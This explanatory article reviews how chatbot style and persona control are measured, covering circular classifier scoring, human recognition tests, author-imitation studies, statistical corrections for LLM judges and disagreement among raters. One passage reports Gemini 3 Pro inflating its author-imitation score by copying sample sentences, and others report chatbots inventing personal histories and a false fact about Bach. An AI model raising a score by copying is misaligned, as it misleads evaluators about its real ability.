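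Smith and colleagues describe what the labels capture as a mixture of "persona traits, moods, tones, and word choice biases". When C75 had the label "businesslike", it told one user that it had studied business administration, so a developer who wanted only a businesslike manner would also get invented details about the chatbot's past. With "angry", it said, "I hate to say it, but English is one of my worst subjects!" With "knowledgeable", it wrongly told a user that Bach came from Bavaria (he was born in Eisenach, in Thuringia).

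### Why the chatbots outscored people

The table shows how often the classifier's label for a generated reply matched the target style. "Uniform" means every style was the target equally often, with about 100 replies each. "Training mix" means styles were targets in proportion to how often they occurred in the training data.

| Chatbot | Style label supplied | BlendedSkillTalk, uniform | BlendedSkillTalk, training mix | Image-Chat, uniform | Image-Chat, training mix |
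|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C100 | yes | 14.0% | 27.8% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| C75 | yes | 11.7% | 23.2% | 17.2% | 29.3% |
| C75 | no | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| C0 | no | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Changing the mix of target styles nearly doubles a chatbot's score, because chatbots are much better at styles that were common in training. For C75, the correlation between how common a style was and how often the chatbot matched it was 0.66. A match rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the mix of styles.

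The 13.0% for human writers comes from Image-Chat, where the styles are about equally common, so the fairest comparison is with the uniform Image-Chat column. In that column, the chatbots matched their target style 17% to 18% of the time. This would suggest that they are better than people at writing in the 217 styles, which is hard to believe.

Much of the explanation is probably that the same classifier labeled the chatbot's training conversations. If the classifier labels any mention of a farm "rustic", the chatbot learns to mention farms when asked to be rustic. When it does so in the test, the classifier labels the reply "rustic" and it counts as a success. The Image-Chat workers didn't know how the classifier assigned labels, and wrote whatever the style word suggested to them. The chatbot could even score well with the wrong labels. If a programmer swapped "caring" and "cruel" wherever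 the classifier produced them, the chatbot would learn the swapped labels and its score would hardly change, even though it would be cruel when asked to be caring.

The shared labels can't be the full explanation, though. The earlier chatbot, which trained on Image-Chat with the workers' own labels and never saw a label from the classifier, matched its target 16.7% of the time in Image-Chat conversations, which is also above 13.0%. However, it had learned from the same Image-Chat examples as the classifier and started from the same Reddit model. The chatbots also search for a highly probable reply, which may favour typical examples of a style, while people's replies are more varied.

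The scoring is circular, but it can still be used to compare the same chatbot with and without the label. Giving C75 the label raised its match rate on BlendedSkillTalk from 0.5% to 11.7%, so the label changes the replies in ways that the classifier can detect. However, the match rate does not measure how often people would recognise the style, and the comparison with human writers is close to meaningless.

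The comparison with plug-and-play control is also unfair to that method because its generator, C0, was not trained on the classifier's labels. A separate classifier scored the methods on an easier task, writing very positive or very negative film reviews. C75 matched the target 82.2% of the time and plug-and-play control 76.7%. With 90 texts per method, that gap could be due to chance.

### Do the labels carry any information?

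Smith and colleagues also tested the labels on replies that people had written, using perplexity. This is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and a conversation $c$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, c)\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. If a style label contains information about a reply, adding the label to $c$ should lower the perplexity.

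Labels lowered C100's perplexity on human replies from BlendedSkillTalk from 10.29 to 9.34 when the classifier had labelled each reply from the reply itself and the line before. Part of that drop may come from C100 never having been trained without labels. But 9.34 is still about 6% lower than the 9.93 of C0, which was always trained without them. C100's perplexity rose to 11.30 when the labels were guessed from the preceding line alone, so bad labels are worse than no labels.

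This result is good evidence that the labels from a classifier with 13% accuracy are not just noise, and the evidence does not depend on text from the chatbots. It is weaker evidence that the labels carry information about style. The classifier read each reply before labelling it, so the label could reflect any feature of the reply. A classifier that sorted replies by topic would also lower the perplexity, because knowing that a reply is about farming helps to predict its words. The test also does not check the names of the styles, so a classifier that swapped "caring" and "cruel" would still pass.

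### What people could recognise

Only people can check whether the names are right. Smith and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a chatbot, choose from five options the personality it was meant to imitate, and rate it from 1 to 5 on four other qualities. Each row of the table covers 110 to 130 conversations.

| Chatbot | Style label supplied | Style guessed correctly | Human-like | Empathetic | Relevant | Engaging |
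|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C100 | yes | 41.3% | 3.86 | 3.93 | 4.03 | 3.87 |
| C75 | yes | 34.9% | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| C75 | no | 18.2% | 4.10 | 4.12 | 4.20 | 4.08 |
| C0 | no | 14.2% | 4.06 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.04 |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the chatbots without a label did no better. Both chatbots with a label did significantly better than both without. Assuming raters either recognised the style or guessed among the five options, they recognised it in about 27% of conversations with C100 and 19% with C75. Humanness fell for both, but only C75's drop was statistically significant. The other three ratings did not change reliably.

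So the label controls something that people can recognise and name, which the classifier's scores alone could not show. But the test provides little evidence about the classifier's accuracy on any particular style. Smith and colleagues chose ten styles that were very common in the training data and were not synonyms: knowledgeable, sympathetic, businesslike, rustic, absentminded, complex, appreciative, youthful, emotional and casual. They never offered "knowledgeable" and "complex" together, because the two were too hard to tell apart. These choices suit a test of control, but they exclude near-synonyms and rare styles, where the classifier is most likely to fail. None of the ten styles is negative, although nearly half of all the labels are.

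Even for these ten, each chatbot had only about 12 conversations per style. Five correct guesses out of 12 would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 72%. The test did not include "sarcastic", "formal" or "warm". Smith and colleagues printed a random selection of replies, and one from the sarcastic setting reads, "I like all kinds of music, but country is my favorite." A developer who wanted sarcasm would need to have people label a sample of replies from that setting and compare their labels with the classifier's. The developer could also use that sample to correct the classifier's count for its errors.

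Smith and colleagues wanted style control partly because a model trained on millions of people's writing is "more of a chameleon" than a consistent conversational agent. Neither of their tests measures whether a chatbot keeps the same style throughout a conversation. The classifier scored single replies, each to a different conversation. The raters saw whole conversations but made only one guess at the end, so they could still correctly identify the style of a chatbot that was very businesslike in its first reply and bland from then on. The chatbot also received the style label again at every turn, so the test would not show how long a style lasts without a reminder.

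### Pooling many replies

A short reply often contains too little evidence for any classifier to identify its style, and the lines in Image-Chat average about 12 words and punctuation marks. *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits* (2019) argues that a trait such as gender should be judged from a set of utterances. Its trait classifiers, which were used both to check the training conversations and to score the chatbots, read several lines joined together, all from speakers with the same trait.

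In *Automatic Evaluation of Neural Personality-based Chatbots*, Xing and Fernández (2018) trained two chatbots to speak as 13 characters from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The Speaker model learned a separate representation of each character. The Personality model got only the character's scores on five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which an existing personality recogniser had estimated from the scripts. To test each chatbot, they took 250 samples of 500 replies for each character and ran the same recogniser on each sample. They then trained a second classifier to identify the character from the five scores. The table gives this classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of each character's samples that it found.

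| Source of the lines | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies with shuffled character names | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Personality model | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Speaker model | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Original scripts | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The shuffled names give a floor and the scripts give a ceiling, so we can see that the chatbots kept some of the differences between the characters but lost most of them. The 13.0% in Smith and colleagues' study is also a score on human text, but it cannot serve as a ceiling because the chatbots scored above it.

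The recogniser had also supplied the Personality model's training scores, so this evaluation was somewhat circular too. Yet the Personality model scored lower than the Speaker model, which was trained without those scores. Xing and Fernández expected this, because a personality type covers more variety than one individual does. Using the same classifier for training and scoring can inflate results, but the inflation may be small compared with other differences between models.

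The test doesn't show whether the chatbot's Joey resembles the Joey of the scripts, because the second classifier was trained on a chatbot's replies and tested on other replies from the same chatbot. Its score measures how well the characters can be told apart, so a chatbot that swapped Joey and Ross throughout would score just as well. Pooling the replies also discards their order, so the test can't detect a change of character during a conversation.

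### A classifier that took no part in training

Large language models can imitate a speaker from a few examples in the prompt. They don't need style labels from a classifier, which removes the direct circularity. In *Meet Your Favorite Character*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave a language model eight lines from a television character and scored its replies with a classifier trained on scripts. When they presented the lines as a made-up conversation instead of a list of quotations, the classifier's average probability for the right character rose from 0.21 to 0.48. Human ratings of style, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose only from 1.20 to 1.33.

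The classifier greatly exaggerated the improvement, if we read its probabilities as amounts of style. But it ranked the study's nine methods almost exactly as the raters did, agreeing on the order of 35 of the 36 pairs. This is the best evidence in this section for classifier scoring, although the raters saw only five characters, chosen because their styles were easy to distinguish. Han and colleagues also used MAUDE to score how well replies fitted the conversation, and the more strongly styled replies scored lower. They suspect that MAUDE penalises unusual language, but the raters also found these replies slightly less appropriate, so some of the drop was probably real.

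### Human text and generated text

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether language models can imitate ordinary writers. They use emails, reviews and blogs instead of chat, but a chatbot developer would use the same method of showing that a classifier works on human text before applying it to generated text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) did this for 400 writers. Each language model received a summary of a text by the target author, usually with five other samples of the author's writing. One of the study's classifiers, a verifier, decides whether two texts have the same author. The table shows its accuracy on human text and how often it matched imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4o to the original text.

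| Type of text | Accuracy on human text | Imitations matched, five samples | Imitations matched, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 89.2% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Emails | 88.9% | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| Forum posts | 87.7% | 63.7% | 56.7% |
| Blogs | 91.4% | 19.4% | 8.2% |

The last column shows the results when GPT-4o had no sample of the author's writing. It could not know the author's style, but the verifier still matched 93% of its news articles to the original. The verifier was probably responding to the content, which was the same in both because GPT-4o wrote its version from a summary of the original. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for similar results from another of their classifiers, which picks the author from a list. This problem was not apparent from the verifier's accuracy of about 90% on human text.

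The classifiers also disagreed about the same texts. In a follow-up with three language models, the verifier matched 19% of the blog imitations to the original. A statistical profile of each author's word use and grammar placed the imitations closer to the right author than to others 83% of the time, about the same as for real blog posts (82%). A developer could reach opposite conclusions about the imitations depending on which number they reported. Wang and colleagues did not run a large human evaluation, so it is hard to tell which measure is more accurate.

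*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) made the task progressively harder. Each of its 636 test items has a reference text and two candidates, and the score is used to pick the candidate closer in style to the reference. Guessing would be right half the time. In the easiest version, the wrong candidate differs from the reference in both author and genre. In the next version, only the author differs. In the hardest version, one language model wrote both candidates for the same request, but was given a sample of the author's writing for only one of them.

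| Score | Different author and genre | Different author only | Both from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance, a style embedding | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |

The hardest version of the test is the closest to comparing two versions of one chatbot, and there GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU was within the margin of error. BLEU does better here than it did on chat replies, perhaps because texts of several hundred words have room for an author's habitual phrases. Short texts were much harder. On Reddit posts, where references averaged 38 words, even the best combination of scores was right only 53.6% of the time.

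Some of the fall may come from errors in the answer key. Jangra and colleagues treat the candidate written with the author's sample as the correct answer, but if the model failed to pick up the style, there is no right choice. People also found style hard to judge. In a small study, annotators agreed 64% of the time on style, compared with 78% on content.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers whose writing was unusually consistent. They measured the distance between texts with an authorship embedding and set a cut-off where it best separated pairs of human reviews by the same author from pairs by different authors. A random pair of human reviews by different authors was farther apart than a random pair by the same author 96% of the time. They counted an imitation as a success if its distance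 from the author's reviews was below the cut-off.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and the other three models never. These rates may understate how well the models imitated the authors. Most of the models' reviews lay in their own region of the embedding, away from all the human authors, so a model could move towards the right author and still miss a cut-off set on human text. The classifier probably overstated how well Smith and colleagues' chatbots controlled style.

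Gemini's lead had a simpler cause, which was that it copied sentences from the sample reviews. Gupta and Ishihara counted the sentences in the imitations that exactly matched one in the samples. They found 743 for Gemini with a simple prompt and 690 with a prompt that told it not to copy, compared with 58 between two sets of reviews by the same human authors. Some repetition is part of a person's style, and most of the other models reused fewer phrases than the human authors did, but Gemini was far outside the human range. A chatbot whose persona includes sample lines could also raise its style score by repeating them. Counting exact matches takes a few lines of code and is worth doing before trusting a high score.

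## Correcting a judge's count with a small human-labelled sample

A judge that makes mistakes can still yield a correct in-character rate if the developer knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Doctors face the same problem with screening tests. Some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative, so the share of positive tests differs from the share of people with the disease. Rogan and Gladen's formula (1978) converts the first share into the second, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. The formula needs a calibration sample, a small set of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. The same correction works equally well for style classifiers.

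### From the observed rate to the true one

Call the true in-character rate $\theta$. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of in-character replies that it labels in character. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of out-of-character replies that it labels out of character. The replies with an "in character" label are then a mixture. Some really are in character, and they make up $q_1\theta$ of all replies. The rest are out-of-character replies that the judge got wrong, and they make up $(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. The observed rate $p$ is the sum:

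$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = (q_0+q_1-1)\theta + (1-q_0)$, so

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose a sarcastic chatbot is in character in 80% of its replies, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The judge correctly labels 0.9 × 80% = 72% of all replies as in character and mislabels 0.1 × 20% = 2% as in character, so the developer sees 74%. The formula corrects this to (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 80%.

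The observed rate is too low here because most replies are in character, so the judge wrongly rejects more replies than it wrongly accepts. For a chatbot that was in character 20% of the time, the same judge would report 26%. The two errors cancel when the true rate is $\theta = (1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, which is 50% for this judge. Raw counts therefore make chatbots look more alike than they are.

The developer has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$. Suppose people label 200 random replies and find 160 in character and 40 out. If the judge agrees with them on 144 of the 160 and 36 of the 40, both estimates are 0.9. Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, although people often disagree about style.

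The method extends to more than two labels, but the developer then needs a table of how often the judge gives each label to replies with each true label. In a simulation with six grades and 200 labelled items, Lee and colleagues' corrected counts were much closer overall to the true distribution than the raw counts were. For Smith and colleagues' 217 styles, the table would have 47,089 cells, so a developer would have to ask about one style at a time.

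### How many human labels the judge saves

The corrected rate is less certain than the judge's huge number of labels might suggest, because the error rates come from a small sample. If the developer runs the judge on so many replies that $p$ is practically exact, the variance of the corrected rate is about

$$\left(\frac{\theta}{q_1+q_0-1}\right)^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + \left(\frac{1-\theta}{q_1+q_0-1}\right)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}$$

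where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled replies that people found in and out of character. In the example, the 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 5.2 points. But the 200 human labels alone would give 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, so running the judge on any number of further replies has gained the developer very little.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854. Even when both are 0.9, the judge helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and a well-tuned chatbot's rate may well be above 83%. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

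The width of the interval also depends on how the developer divides the labels between in-character replies and lapses. Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from estimating the judge's sensitivity, because most replies are in character. Labelling 100 replies of each kind would widen the interval to 6.1 points on either side. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the judge's apparent error rates to divide the rest. But the developer doesn't know which kind a reply is until someone labels it, so finding enough rare lapses can take many more labels than the calibration sample contains.

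Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for any machine-learning predictions, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. It takes the judge's rate on the large set and adds the average difference between the human label $Y$ and the judge's label $\hat{Y}$ in the calibration sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_j - \hat Y_j)$$

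In the example, people marked 160 of the 200 replies as in character, and the judge marked 148 (144 correctly and 4 by mistake). The difference of 12 replies is 6 percentage points, and adding it to the judge's 74% gives 80%. The method needs no assumptions about how the judge works, but the calibration sample has to be a random sample of the replies under test.

With a poor judge, the difference is so noisy that the interval can be wider than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

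$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the rate that people found in the calibration sample, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's rates on the test replies and on the calibration sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, and it can be estimated from the calibration sample.

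*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large random samples, prediction-powered intervals are narrower than Rogan–Gladen intervals unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ intervals with the best weight are narrower still. The table gives the half-width of each 95% interval in percentage points, calculated from the paper's variance formulas for 200 labelled replies and an unlimited number of judged ones.

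| Method | True rate 80%, judge 0.9 | True rate 95%, judge 0.9 | True rate 80%, judge 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 | 5.2 | 15.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.3 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| PPI++ | 3.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

For the chatbot that is in character 95% of the time, only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone, and its estimate from 200 labels is about as good as one from 270 labels without it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation. For style, a judge that classifies 90% of replies correctly can therefore at best halve the labelling for a chatbot that is in character more than 90% of the time. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when strong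 models judged much weaker ones.

Real judges can be much worse than the ones in the table. Chen and colleagues took comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models from Chatbot Arena, and used 10% of the human votes for calibration. The average full widths of the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are so wide that they leave the win rate almost unknown. The calibration sets had only 41 to 49 votes, but those votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so even PPI++ seems to have gained nothing from the judges.

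### Using one calibration sample for several chatbots

The main reason to accept the Rogan–Gladen correction's wider intervals is that it can remain valid when the true rate changes. Suppose the calibration sample comes from an old version of the chatbot that was in character only half the time. If the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, its errors on that version cancel out, so prediction-powered inference would leave the judge's score of 74% for the new version unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 80%, because it uses the judge's error rates on each kind of reply rather than the net error on the old mixture.

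A developer could therefore label one sample and reuse it for every later version, which would save far more labels than either method saves on a single chatbot. This works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every version's replies. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout, although they acknowledge that reply length or style could affect the judge's errors. This is a serious weakness for style control, because style is what the developer is changing.

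Suppose the developer makes the chatbot's sarcasm drier. The new version is still in character 80% of the time, but the judge misses more of the understated jokes and its sensitivity falls to 0.7. The observed rate is now 0.7 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 58%. Correcting it with the first version's calibration gives (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 60%, so the developer sees a 20-point drop even though the true rate hasn't changed. The raw gap was 16 points, and dividing by 0.80 widened it to 20. With the new version's own sensitivity, the corrected rate would be 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%.

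Lee and colleagues' experiments don't test this case. For each of six models in Chatbot Arena, they drew the calibration sample from that model's own comparisons. Their only evidence that the correction still works when the true rate changes comes from a simulation that kept the judge's error rates fixed. The comparisons Chen and colleagues studied suggest that real error rates vary. The specificity of GPT-4o mini was 0.74 when Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 against Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 votes, so part of the spread is noise.

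Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption. The small models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two larger models judged whether the answers were correct. Fiedler summarises a judge by Youden's $J$, which is $q_0+q_1-1$, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

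The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, with Mistral Large as the judge. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology (true difference +0.048) | Mathematics (true difference +0.003) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | −0.127 [−0.173, −0.079] | −0.046 [−0.078, −0.016] |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared sample | −0.330 [−0.493, −0.194] | −0.089 [−0.156, −0.030] |
| Rogan–Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.002 [−0.635, +0.528] | −0.037 [−0.176, +0.081] |
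| PPI++, a sample for each model | +0.149 [+0.059, +0.237] | −0.009 [−0.084, +0.059] |

In biology, the raw count put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Separate samples removed most of the bias from the Rogan–Gladen estimate but left it too uncertain to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

The mathematics result may worry a developer more. The judge's $J$ was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, so a routine check would not have ruled out equal error rates. Yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, and treats a small difference in $J$ as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a sample. These questions had right answers. Fiedler did not test style,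 but I would be surprised if judges erred more evenly on it.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the true labels 90% of the time can still overestimate one model's rate by 10 points and underestimate another's by 10. Without further assumptions, its raw counts can rank two chatbots reliably only if their true rates differ by more than 20 points.

### Corrected rates below zero

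A small calibration sample can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) had four language models recommend items from three catalogues and used a judge to decide whether each item was in the catalogue. For films, the judge marked between 0.6% and 2.7% of the recommendations as missing. The Rogan–Gladen correction put three of the four rates below zero.

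Ravikumar attributes this to having human labels for only three film titles that really were missing, but the published figures suggest that the sample had too few titles that were in the catalogue. They imply that the film sample had 43 titles and that the judge made one mistake, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalogue. Its false-alarm rate in the sample was therefore 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four observed rates, so subtracting it from those three gives negative numbers. With one error in 40, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%.

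The same problem occurs at the other end of the scale with a well-tuned chatbot. If the judge labels 96% of the chatbot's replies in character, and its sensitivity and specificity on the calibration sample are 0.95 and 0.90, the corrected rate is 101%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, which removes the impossible values but adds no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and lets those rates differ between groups of outputs.

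### Early and late turns

The judge's error rate can also change within a conversation. Suppose a chatbot's replies are in character 80% of the time, both early and late in the conversation. Early on, its sarcasm is easy to recognise, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9. By the hundredth turn, many of its jokes refer to something the user said much earlier. A judge that reads only the latest reply misses them, so its sensitivity falls to 0.7.

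The arithmetic is the same as for the two chatbots. The observed rate falls from 74% to 58%, and a correction based on early turns makes that a drop from 80% to 60%. A developer would probably call this drift, although the character has not changed.

The judge's errors can also hide real drift. Suppose the true rate falls from 80% to 60%, but the judge reads the whole conversation, and the earlier sarcasm leads it to label many flat replies sarcastic. If its sensitivity stays at 0.9 and its specificity falls to 0.5, the observed rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 74%, the same as before.

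To tell these cases apart, the developer needs human labels from late turns. In the first example, people would mark about 80 of 100 late replies as in character and the judge would mark about 58, a gap of 22, compared with a gap of about 6 in 100 for early turns. Sampling error on the late gap is only about 5 replies, so 100 labels would usually be enough to detect a change this large, but not a change of a few replies per 100. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long replies, and a developer could do the same for early and late turns.

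Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, make this kind of check routine. They calibrate the judge on one system, then label a small sample from each new system or time period and test whether the average error is still zero. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the calibration carried over to three other systems but failed for one they had deliberately made unhelpful, whose replies the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on average. The experiment shows that the check can catch a large failure, but because the reference labels came from GPT-5, it doesn't show how often a calibration against human labels would carry over.

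### False instability and false stability

So far the errors have distorted the in-character rate. They distort measures of consistency even more, because a judge can make a mistake on either of the two replies in a comparison. Take a chatbot that is always in character, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 whose errors are independent from reply to reply. Two successive replies get different labels if the judge is right about the first and wrong about the second, or the other way round:

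$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

The chatbot stays in character throughout, but it appears to slip in or out of character in 18% of pairs of successive replies. In a conversation with ten replies, the chance that at least one is wrongly marked as a lapse is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

If sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, and the errors are independent, the observed share of pairs with different labels is

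$$D = 2q(1-q) + (2q-1)^2 s$$

where $s$ is the share of pairs in which the character really changes. For this judge, $D = 0.18 + 0.64s$. A chatbot that really changed between 10% of successive replies would show changes in about 24%, and most of those would be errors. The developer can solve for $s$, but only if the errors really are independent. If the judge misses every joke in certain conversations and none in the rest, it makes the same number of errors without producing any false changes.

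Some of this noise appears even when the text stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that task. Two single runs would disagree at least that often, since either could differ from the majority. The rate varied widely between tasks, with a median of only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but a high of 56% on one task. The paired answers were deliberately close, so a judge labelling obvious sarcasm should be more consistent. The order of the answers also varied at random, so some of the changes reflect a preference for one position.

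Repeating the judgement can reduce random errors but not systematic ones. If errors were independent between runs, taking the majority of three labels would raise sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.97 and cut false changes from 18% of pairs to about 5%. Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs, on average, for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

A lenient judge creates the opposite problem. Suppose a chatbot alternates between in-character and out-of-character replies, so every successive pair differs. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.40 would give different labels to the two replies in only 40% of the pairs. A judge that labels every reply "in character" would give a rate of 100% and no changes, so the chatbot would look perfectly stable. The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is then zero, so no calibration sample, however large, could recover the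 true rate from that judge's labels.

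## When people do not agree on the right label

A calibration sample can only correct a judge towards the labels people gave, and for style those labels are often doubtful. Researchers usually collect several ratings of each reply and treat the majority answer as the only correct one, called the gold label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this goes wrong when a rater could reasonably give more than one answer, which they call rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the rater lacks context, since the same remark may be sarcastic from a rival and sincere from a friend, or because nobody has defined the quality precisely enough to settle borderline cases.

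### One vote, three possible causes

Suppose a user writes, "My train is late again," and the chatbot replies, "Classic. Trains and punctuality, never seen in the same room." Ten raters have to label the reply "casual" or "sarcastic". All ten think either label would do, but they may choose only one, and seven choose "casual". "Casual" becomes the gold label, so a judge that chooses "sarcastic" gets no credit, even though every rater would have accepted its answer.

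Making raters pick one label is called forced choice. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which is every label that could reasonably apply. Guerdan and colleagues model how one turns into the other. For a single reply, let $\theta$ list the share of raters who hold each response set. A matrix $E$ describes rater error, such as overlooking a label that fits, and a matrix $F$ gives the probability that a rater with a certain response set picks each label when only one is allowed. The forced-choice proportions are then

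$$o = F E \theta$$

So a vote can be split because raters interpret the reply differently ($\theta$), because some of them make mistakes ($E$), or because they had to choose between labels they found equally acceptable ($F$). The vote alone doesn't show which of these happened. Three quite different groups of raters could have produced the result in the example:

| What the ten raters think | Would accept "casual" | Would accept "sarcastic" | Forced-choice vote |
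|---|---|---|---|
| All accept both labels | 10 | 10 | 7 to 3 |
| Seven accept only "casual", three only "sarcastic" | 7 | 3 | 7 to 3 |
| All accept only "casual", but three answer carelessly | 10 | 0 | 7 to 3 |

If a judge chooses "sarcastic", its answer is acceptable in the first case, a minority view in the second, and wrong in the third.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced-choice proportions reveal the response sets only when the task tells raters what to do if several labels fit. The example has three possible response sets (casual, sarcastic, or both), but the vote gives only two proportions, which always add up to one. Adding a "both" option with clear instructions solves this. It would not identify the careless raters, but a developer could look for them by asking the same people again.

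The choice of agreement measure can therefore decide which judge looks better. Suppose judge A accepts only "casual" for this reply, while judge B accepts both labels but picks "sarcastic" when it has to choose. If the raters' forced-choice label is "casual", A is right and B is wrong. If we instead record whether each label is accepted, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no in the order (casual, sarcastic), the raters' answer and B's are both (1, 1) and A's is (1, 0). B then has no error, and A has a squared error of 1.

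### Choosing a judge for eleven tasks

To find out how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues used existing human ratings for 11 tasks, with 200 items each. One task was to rate the toxicity of online comments, three were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and five were to judge the quality or factual accuracy of summaries. The other two used replies from Topical-Chat, the collection on which Mehri and Eskenazi tested USR, and asked whether a reply was understandable and whether it used the supplied fact. The eight judges included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge rated every item ten times with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a prompt that asked for response sets.

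They then used each of several agreement measures to select the best judge. Some measures, including the plain hit rate and Cohen's kappa, compared the judge's most frequent label with the gold label. Others compared the split of human votes (70% to 30%, say) with the split in the judge's repeated answers. They also proposed their own measure, the mean squared error between the share of people who would accept each label and the share of judge runs that would accept it.

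The choice of judge was evaluated by how well the selected judge blocked the same items people would, and how accurately it estimated the frequency of a property in a system's outputs. A developer needs a judge that can do the first task to block out-of-character replies, and the second to report an in-character rate.

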